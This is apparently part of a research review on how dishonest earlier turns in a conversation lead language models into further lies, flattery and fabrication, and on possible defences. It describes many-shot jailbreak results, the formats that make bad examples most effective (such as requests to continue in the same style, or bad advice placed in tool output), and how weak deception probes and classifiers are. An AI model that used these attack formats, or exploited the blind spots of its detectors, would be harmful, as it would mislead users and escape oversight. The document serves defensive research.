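Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Attention heads are components that move information from one part of the text to another. After training, they reset these heads to the values they had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The trained model therefore still carried cues to the answer through these heads, and a kind of cue that training had not covered could affect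 the answer in the same way.

Self-report fine-tuning still shows the widest transfer in the literature. It carried over from small factual errors to hidden objectives, but only in what the model admitted when questioned.

### Other formats and roles

When Anil and colleagues changed the role labels in their insult test, the attack grew stronger, with a shift in the intercept but not the slope. They suggest this happened because the new formats lay outside the model's alignment training.

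If recovery training only raises the intercept, the gain may be limited to the formats in the training data, and the trainer would have to include every format an attacker might use. A lower slope might transfer more easily to new formats, since the model seems to learn from the examples in the same way whatever the labels. Ackerman and Panickssery's use of many fake tags is consistent with this, but they did not publish a matching run without the tags.

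The gains also depend on where the cue appears in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained models with the cue before the question, then tested them with it elsewhere. When the cue came at the very end, activation matching and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues, and output matching made Llama slightly worse than before training. Late cues are often stronger even without training, so they also compared cues that the untrained model followed about equally often before and after the answer options. For these cues, activation matching on Llama removed 82% of the effect in the earlier position and 17% in the later one. The tests moved cues within one multiple-choice prompt, not between turns in a conversation, but the result is a reason to place seeded lies at different distances from the final question.

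Liu and colleagues studied how the presentation of bad text changes its effect, without training any models. In their main experiment, described earlier, eight examples of reckless advice made Gemini 3.1 Pro give misaligned answers to largely unrelated questions about 31% of the time. The examples were blocks of text in a single message, not genuine assistant turns. Each block contained a prompt and a response, and the message ended with an empty slot for the next response.

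Liu and colleagues then presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 30.0 percentage points to 0.6% for financial advice, and by 31.6 points to 0.8% for sports advice. It fell in all ten sets of examples for each topic, by 11 to 44 points. The difference also appeared on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. For false beliefs, the closest of their materials to lies, the difference was smaller, at 16.4 points (17.2% against 0.8%).

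To find out which part of the presentation was responsible, they put one set of eight pieces of financial advice into several formats:

| Format of the same financial advice | Misaligned answers from Gemini (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt-and-response examples with an empty slot | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
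| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| Log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0 |

The rate of misaligned answers depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout alone had no effect. Gemini gave no misaligned answers when the documents contained good advice and the prompt included a request to continue it. With documents that stated false beliefs, the request raised the rate from 0.8% to 32.8%.

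Another experiment used real conversation histories, with the bad advice in either earlier assistant turns or tool output. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with and without a request to continue the earlier pattern.

| Model and advice | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
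| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini followed the bad pattern almost equally in both roles, while Grok followed it only when the pattern appeared to be the assistant's own. Grok's difference between roles is large, but it comes from three sets of examples and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The Gemini figures are probably too low, because in a small sample weighted towards hard cases, a human rater judged all 11 of Gemini's replies to the request misaligned, while the judging model had flagged only 2.

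Training data for a model like Gemini should therefore include false statements in both tool outputs and assistant turns, though this may matter much less for Grok. Both models probably need histories in which the user asks for more of the same. Recovery training that used only real assistant tags and a neutral final question would omit the formats that were most damaging here.

The results are less alarming for the customer in the shop, because she never asks the assistant to continue in the same style. But Liu and colleagues measured spread to other subjects, and her next question is about the same phone. In another of their experiments, Gemini retrieved a mix of good and bad documents and answered questions on the documents' topic. When asked to continue in the same style, it gave unsafe answers 18.8% of the time on finance and 54.5% on sports. On the full set of mostly unrelated questions,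 the finance documents led to misaligned answers only 2.7% of the time. A test of recovery that asked only unrelated questions could therefore miss most of the problem.

In the small test described earlier, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents. A group of open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent difference, even with 128 examples in the largest tests. These experiments can't show what variety of training made those models resistant, because their developers have not published the training data.

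### Longer histories

Of the four kinds of transfer, transfer to longer histories has had the least direct testing. Anil and colleagues tested at lengths beyond those used in training, but their training had not flattened the slope, so they could not test whether flattening transfers. Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope but did not test beyond their training lengths. The encouraging results from adversarial training on short attacks come from suffix attacks, and none of these experiments used lies.

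### Whether the forms of dishonesty share a cause

If lying, flattery and fabrication all came from one underlying disposition, training against one of them should reduce the others. The best behavioural evidence for this comes from training models on bad examples. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or mistaken medical advice, then tested the resulting models on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

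The model's honesty score on the part of MASK about providing facts was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. After learning to give wrong answers in one field, the model was more likely to contradict its own beliefs in others. However, training on wrong mathematics did not lower honesty on the part of MASK about disinformation.

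Hu and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, but the evidence of spread is weaker. The rate was 14% after training on normal medical data and 26% after bad medical data. The percentages suggest about 43 questions, which would mean 6 and 11 sycophantic answers. In a separate run, ordinary instruction data with no bad examples raised the rate from 14% to 28%, so at least some of the apparent spread could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

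By contrast, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on sycophantic data raised several measures of misalignment, including willingness to lie about facts, by less than 5 percentage points. If flattery and lying came from the same disposition, the effect would probably be larger.

Good behaviour also won't necessarily spread through training just because bad behaviour does. One kind of bad data might be enough to damage a model's general habit of honesty, but fully repairing it might require examples of every kind.

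Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a shared cause inside twelve open models and found that many of the same attention heads respond to a false statement on its own and to a user's false belief. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but did not change the model's ability to judge facts. These heads seem to carry a signal that a statement is false, which the model needs in order to disagree. They also partly overlapped with the heads most active when a model lies on instruction, by 25% to 74% depending on the model.

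Agreement with opinions, which have no correct answer, used many of the same heads but produced a signal pointing in an unrelated direction. When Pandey trained two models against sycophancy, it fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but a test of the shared signal gave almost the same result as before, so the training had changed how the models used the signal rather than the signal itself. A shared signal makes transfer possible, but a model could still learn to act on it when a user is wrong and not when its own earlier turn was wrong.

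The main evidence against a single cause comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a deceptive reply above an honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A standard probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe across all the datasets reached 0.721, while choosing a different probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

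The larger gain is a best case because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, which would produce some improvement by chance alone. The probes were also trained only on simple factual statements, so their failures may reflect narrow training data as much as separate kinds of deception.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect one kind of truth, such as definitions or logic. These probes worked well on other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the model had a general signal that the narrower training data was not enough to find. The same may be true of recovery training. If so, it would be better to mix lies, flattery and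 fabrications in the training data from the start.

However, when Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the general direction, its answers became slightly worse, while pushing along the specific directions improved them. This suggests that the model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

Ying and colleagues' result and Pandey's may both hold, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Pandey compared the model's state just before it replied to a user whose belief was right with its state just before it replied to one whose belief was wrong. Ying and colleagues looked at the model's state during its reply. A model could represent the user's mistake much like any other falsehood and still represent its own agreement with that mistake differently from an ordinary lie.

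Even sycophancy may cover several distinct behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user have separate representations. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), pushing Gemma-3 towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning them under pressure from the user. The degree of separation may also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does.

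Transfer between lying and agreeing with a user's factual errors seems plausible, because both involve a falsehood that the model can detect. Transfer to undeserved praise, as with the three clumsy poems, seems less likely. There is almost no evidence about transfer to invented references. The student's assistant may not be able to distinguish real articles from invented ones, so there may be no signal of falsehood to use.

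### The train-and-test grid

Researchers could settle the question by training copies of one model on different forms of dishonest history and testing every copy on lies, flattery and fabrications. Three copies would each train on one form, three on a different pair of forms, and one on all three. The copies trained on pairs matter most in practice, because a developer will train on every form it can think of and worry that it missed one. Another copy would train only on ordinary conversations, to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself.

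The topic should stay the same across the three forms so that the effect of a new form can be separated from the effect of a new subject. In the shop, the assistant could lie about the battery, tell the customer that an obviously bad choice of case is brilliant, or invent a magazine review. Researchers would vary the number of dishonest turns from zero to at least twice as many as in the longest training history, sample replies, and fit a starting point and a slope for each combination of training and test.

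A hypothetical example shows why one prefix length isn't enough. Suppose a copy of the model has trained only on lies, and that the log odds of a dishonest reply after N dishonest turns are b + γN, as in the simple Bayesian law. Here b is the log odds before any dishonest turns, and γ is the change with each additional one.

| History in the test | b | γ | Dishonest replies after 8 turns | After 32 turns | Turns until the odds are even |
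|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any form, before training | −4 | 0.25 | 12% | 98% | 16 |
| Lies, after training | −4 | 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 80 |
| Flattery, after training | −6 | 0.25 | 2% | 88% | 24 |
| Fabrications, after training | −4 | 0.25 | 12% | 98% | 16 |

After 8 turns, the training seems to have helped even more against flattery than against the lies it targeted. After 32 turns, most of the gain on flattery is gone, because only the improvement in the starting point transferred.

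If the three forms share a cause, training on any one of them should lower the slope for all three. Otherwise, the slope should fall only for the forms in the training data. A model that has only learned to ignore earlier assistant turns would also have lower slopes for all three, so each test needs a matching version in which the earlier turns are true and the user relies on one of them.

Researchers can't save money by running only half of the grid, because transfer from one form of dishonest history to another may not match transfer in the other direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how training one trait into a model changed its other traits. The correlation between the effect of trait A on trait B and the effect of B on A was only 0.18 with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.56 with reinforcement learning. General drift from fine-tuning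 predicted much of the supervised result, whatever the target trait, which is another reason to include the copy trained on ordinary conversations.

Gupta and colleagues' study is the closest to this design. It has one training cue, six test cues, several positions and a check on correct cues, but it doesn't vary the length of the history or fit curves. Their methods and the grid could use the same models. Running the grid on both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B would also test whether the internal evidence helps predict transfer. If it does, training against agreement with factual errors should reduce agreement with bad opinions more in Gemma than in Llama.

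## What can classifying or rewriting the input do that training does not?

Retraining a model requires its weights. A business that uses a model through an API doesn't have them, but it controls the text it sends. It can flag a suspicious history, add to it, or remove parts of it, and it can consult sources the model can't access, such as a library catalogue. Stripping role tags is one such measure, but it doesn't address false turns that a model really wrote. The measures below act on content instead. Most of their tests used harmful requests or misread instructions, and none used a long series of lies.

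### Warnings and refusals

Anil and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. One addition put 20 other harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written. At 205 shots, this reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 61% to 54%.

The other addition was a pair of warnings. A paragraph before the attack told the model that the coming question might try to trick it into going against its core values, but might also be harmless. A sentence after the final question reminded it to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. With both in place, the rate at 205 shots fell to 2% and stayed low at every length tested.

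The paper's main text gives these figures for requests about deception, while its appendix describes questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because without any defence Claude 2.0's rate at 205 shots was 73% for deception but averaged 59% over the four categories, which is much closer to 61%. Either way, the 2% is how often the model helped with harmful requests, not how often it lied to the user.

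Twenty refusals may have done little because the bad examples outnumbered them ten to one. Under the Bayesian account, the number of good examples would have to grow with the number of bad ones, and Anil and colleagues note that a defence that must grow with the attack is impractical. A warning doesn't compete with the bad examples by number. Its last sentence also comes right before the reply, but the experiment always used both warnings together, so we can't tell how much that placement mattered.

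Anil and colleagues did not test whether either addition makes a model worse in ordinary use. A warning on every prompt could make a model refuse more innocent questions, or disregard examples that a user supplied for good reason. In their post on the attack, they wrote that they were still studying these trade-offs.

These warnings would also need different wording for a dishonest prefix, because they make the model suspicious of the question, and the customer's question about her warranty is innocent. A reminder prompt in *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several turns, is a little closer to what is needed because it tells the model to review the whole conversation before replying. But it tells the model to look for the user's aims and framing, not for false statements by the assistant. A suitable warning would tell the model to check its earlier answers against the product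 sheet. Tsui's result with the single word "Wait" suggests that even a short prompt can help with errors, but nobody appears to have tested such a warning on seeded lies.

### One refusal after the question

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds a single exchange after the user's question. In that exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant says it can't help. SafeEnd uses the same exchange for every attack and every model.

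The table compares SafeEnd with three other changes to the input and with the two fine-tuned baselines, MTSA and MUSE. The perplexity filter screens out text to which a language model assigns low probability. Goal prioritisation, as implemented here, generates five candidate replies and ranks them. The success rates are for many-shot attacks with harmful requests from HarmBench alone. The last column shows Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-context work.

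| Defence | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama's average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 33.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Ten refusals added to the prompt | 55.0 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0 | 16.5 | 31.3 |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0 | 14.5 | 32.1 |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 3.5 | 33.6 |

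SafeEnd did far better than the fine-tuned models and had smaller side effects. On one test, Llama's refusals of harmless requests barely rose, to 9.2%, whereas MUSE had tripled them. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds per query. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had less room to improve, but attack success on them still fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. The comparison leaves out Anil and colleagues' warnings, the best earlier defence of this kind, and attackers who know about the added exchange and write their attacks to get around it.

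The effect depended mostly on the exchange's position. On Llama, attack success was 58.0% with the same exchange at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. This may be another reason why refusals placed before the attack did so little to protect Claude 2.0.

SafeEnd also kept the attack's success rate at about 4% or less on all four models in that test as the number of shots grew from 32 to 256. This result would be expected if the examples had stopped working, but the NLL can still be falling when the success rate is near zero. Nobody has published a curve of NLL against the number of shots, which would show whether SafeEnd changes the slope or only the starting point.

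### Examples as implicit fine-tuning

The researchers designed SafeEnd around a theory of why many-shot attacks work. They first fed Llama and Qwen a harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples, and recorded each model's internal state at the last token. They plotted these states in two dimensions that capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the states lay among those for harmful prompts, which the models normally refuse. Each increase in the number of examples moved the states further towards the harmless side, and by 16 examples they had crossed into it.

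The theory explains this drift by comparing reading with training. If someone fine-tuned the model on the harmful answers, each step would change the weights in the direction that makes those answers more likely. The theory holds that reading the same answers in the context shifts the activations in nearly the same way, although the weights stay fixed:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

Here ΔZ is the shift in the activation Z for the final question, N is the number of examples, Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th harmful answer, η is an effective learning rate, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. On this view, one refusal at the end acts as a training step in the opposite direction.

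The paper calls parts of this a proof, but several steps are approximations or assumptions. The formula keeps only the first term of a series, which is accurate when the total shift is small, but a successful attack presumably involves a large one. More importantly, the derivation assumes that the context acts like a gradient step on the harmful answers, so it can't establish that. A separate formula rewrites the effect of each context token as a small change to one layer's weights, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would change the weights in the same direction.

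Dividing by N is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average. With a fixed η, sixteen similar examples would then shift the activation about as far as one. The measured drift grew with each increase in N, so η would have to grow with N to match it.

The explanation of the defence is even less rigorous. In models like these, later tokens can't alter the activations of earlier ones, so an exchange placed after the question can't move the question's representation back. It has to act where the reply begins. The researchers argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations, which gives each refusal a strong, focused push. They don't report measurements comparing the size of this push with that of the harmful examples.

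The drift also doesn't determine what the model will do. Undefended Qwen complied with only 22% of harmful requests at 32 shots, although its activations had already crossed over at 16 shots.

According to the theory, one example works because refusals are so alike. SafeEnd's measured results don't depend on this being true, but if it is, the method is unlikely to work on lies, because the honest replies to the customer, the poet and the student have almost nothing in common. One could append an exchange in which an assistant admits and corrects a mistake, but this might also lead the model to retract true statements.

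### Why lies are hard to flag

A classifier can often recognise a harmful request from its words alone, but a claim that a phone is waterproof down to ten metres reads the same whether it is true or false. To catch lies, flattery or invented references, a classifier needs the same outside evidence as a trainer grading recovery turns, such as a product sheet, a judgement of the poems being praised or a library catalogue.

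*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, includes this requirement in its definition of deception. A judge compares the assistant's statements with the documents and tool outputs supplied for scoring, not with the judge's own knowledge. The judge doesn't try to establish intent, because a transcript doesn't show it. This approach works better in the shop case than in the poet case.

Checking each statement can miss deception even when the facts are available. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives the example of a support agent helping a user choose a laptop. The user wants, among other things, a long battery life and a light machine, and the laptop has neither. The agent never makes a clearly false claim, so two measures of deception come out at zero. A third measure, which compares what the user ends up believing with the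 truth, detects the deception. Detecting this kind of deception in a prefix therefore requires modelling what the user comes to believe as well as checking the assistant's statements.

Detectors that look inside the model have a different problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt may change what a model believes instead of making it lie. After twenty false statements about a phone, a model might treat them as true within that conversation. A detector looking for signs of lying might then find none in the model's next false answer, though the answer would mislead the customer just as badly.

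### The base rate

The problem is worse when dishonest prefixes are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 has one, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 have a dishonest prefix. The classifier flags 99 of those and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only about 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

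A larger share of the classifier's flags are correct where dishonest histories are more common. If 1 conversation in 20 were affected, as might happen among transcripts pasted in from an older model known to flatter, about 84% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The acceptable number of false flags also depends on what a flag triggers. An operator could tolerate adding "check your earlier answers against the product sheet" to 10,000 honest conversations, but not blocking them.

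Real detectors are also less accurate than this invented one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known probe that earlier researchers had reported as catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how the threshold was set, the probe caught 73.2%. At the same base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.7% of its flags would be correct.

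They also tested four detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One type invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another gave uncritical praise to users who seemed to work at Anthropic. These behaviors are unusually close to two of the three kinds of dishonest prefix. Three of the detectors read activations or token probabilities, and their balanced accuracies were between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. A judge model that read the hidden reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept models whose reasoning revealed that they were hiding something. If 0.82 meant catching 82% of cases with an 18% false alarm rate, about 1 flag in 2,200 would be correct at that base rate.

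Cooney and colleagues asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour, for example whether it deliberately fabricated citations. They tried to detect the false denial, not the fabricated citations themselves, so even this study didn't test dishonest histories.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A few recent systems read a whole conversation. The auditor in *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long simulated interactions, is the closest to what an operator would need. It is a language model that judges each round using the entire history, so it can detect when one answer contradicts another. It labels deception as falsification, concealment or equivocation and rates its severity from 0 to 4.

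*Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) reports a classifier with a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.64 on conversations cut to three turns, but it detects harmful conversation patterns rather than lying assistants. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes for four open models on kinds of lie left out of the probes' training, but each test item is a single question and reply. No published classifier appears to have known error rates on long dishonest prefixes, so any estimate of how useful one would be is guesswork.

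A model that reviews the input may do worse when it reads the whole conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method called AC3, in which a separate model reviews a conversation before each reply. When the reviewer worked out the user's request from only the user's and system messages, the assistant solved 80% of difficult mathematics problems. When the reviewer also saw the assistant's faulty turns, the assistant solved 40%, compared with 60% when there was no reviewer. On programming problems, including the faulty turns lowered the success rate from 53% to 11%. Telling the reviewer to rely only on the user's requirements did not eliminate the difference. Each figure comes from a single run on about 20 conversations, but the drops are large.

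These conversations contained misread requests, not lies. If the effect carries over to lies, a reviewer for the shop should answer the customer's questions from the product sheet before seeing the assistant's answers, then compare the two sets.

### Dropping the assistant's turns

An operator can delete all of the assistant's earlier turns instead of judging them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations with four models and had GPT-5 compare the replies. Replacing every earlier assistant turn with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping the full conversation, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

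They also looked for earlier output that spoiled later replies, and found that 27 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 repeated a false fact from an earlier turn. When they replaced the assistant's turns with unrelated text of the same length and generated those 27 replies again, none showed the problem. The false facts were mistakes, not lies, and a model did the labelling. But at that rate of nearly 4%, about 79% of the hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct. Carried-over falsehoods may therefore be a much more practical target than deliberate attacks.

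Replacing the assistant's turns with one-sentence summaries often led to better replies than keeping the full text. Summaries are less promising against lies, because an accurate summary of a lie repeats it. In the AC3 experiments, a model instructed to condense the history faithfully wrote 340 summaries without pointing out an assistant error, and the summaries did not improve the results.

The losses are severe when later work depends on what the assistant did. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in two settings. In the first, a user gradually reveals what a database query should do. In the second, the assistant uses diagnostic tools to fix a customer's phone service. AC3's reset replaces the conversation with a restatement of the user's request and any earlier work the reviewer judged correct.

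| Task and model | Full history | Assistant turns dropped | AC3 reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, GPT-5.4-mini | 56.1 | 69.2 | 75.7 |
| Phone service, GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| Phone service, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| Phone service, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 71.9 |

Removing the assistant's own turns also removed every test result it had fetched, so it repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. The reset avoided this problem but never did better than leaving the history unchanged, though its shortfalls of 7 to 12 points could be due to chance.

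The reset doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones, either. The researchers inserted one false and one true statement, in the same form, into the assistant's side of database and programming conversations. The reset removed the false statement in 123 of 126 cases, but it also removed most of the true ones.

As with output matching, the model may then answer the warranty question truthfully, but it won't correct the earlier lies, because they are no longer in its input. The reset also relies on the user's messages to establish what is right. That works when the assistant has misread a request, since the user knows what she asked for, but not for the student, whose messages contain nothing about which articles exist.

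### Finding and fixing the faulty turn

Repairing one turn of the input would leave the rest intact. In the AC3 study, researchers removed 111 naturally occurring passages one at a time and measured how the final answer changed. Removal made almost no difference on average, but a minority of passages caused most of the harm, so finding them would be worth some effort.

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) propose Loci, a method for finding the step where a conversation went wrong. Loci treats a conversation as a search through a finite list of things the user might want. Each exchange rules some of them out, and a misreading can rule out the right one. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates the probability of each remaining candidate. It then scores each earlier step by adding up the probabilities of the candidates that step ruled out.

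For example, suppose a user asks for a flight after 6 p.m., the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", and the user rejects the flight it offers. If Loci now gives the evening flights a combined probability of 0.9, the step that excluded them scores 0.9. A step that excluded only an expensive flight, whose probability is 0.1, scores 0.1. Loci deletes a step if its score is high enough, prompts the user to confirm it if the score is intermediate, and keeps it otherwise.

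Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, where the errors arose naturally. In each of four domains, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative to reach the right answer after a wrong guess. Starting from scratch took about 42 interactions on average, and Loci took about 8. Recovery took longer when Llama had to identify which of its own earlier steps was wrong, and using Loci's scores shortened it by 41%. This agrees with the AC3 result that a model exposed to faulty turns is a poor judge of them.

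The advantage was smaller when lost information was easy to get back. In simulated bookings for services such as hotels, Loci needed 2.63 interactions and restarting needed 3.17. Deleting every suspect step without checking it worked better there than Loci's mixed policy, because the assistant could ask for the information again.

Loci relies on failures the user can see and on a short list of possibilities, and a dishonest prefix may provide neither. A user who wants an evening flight can see that the assistant has offered a morning one, but the shop's customer has no reason to object to a false claim about her phone until it gets wet. A short list of possibilities exists for flights, but not for every claim an assistant might make. The system could still check doubtful claims, but instead of asking the user to confirm them, it could look them up in the product sheet, correct any errors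 in the history, and tell the customer about the corrections.

*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) takes a simpler approach by letting users edit or prune earlier turns themselves. This helps with errors a user has noticed, such as an outdated instruction, but offers little protection against lies the user has not noticed.

### Where control ends

All these measures depend on someone running them. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the warning, the classifier or the repair step. The effects of training are part of the weights, although anyone who has the weights can change them with further training.

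When a model runs behind an API, the developer can screen the text that reaches its servers. But the developer usually doesn't have the shop's stock records or the library's catalogue, so it has trouble telling which earlier answers were false. The shop has the records and can add its own checks. Each check adds overhead, and AC3's reviewer needs two or three extra model calls for every turn it examines.

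The shop may have written the lies itself. If it puts "Yes, down to ten metres" into the history to sell more phones, it won't install a filter that removes it. It could also leave the true product sheet out of the context, and then neither a filter run by the developer nor the model would have anything to check the claim against.
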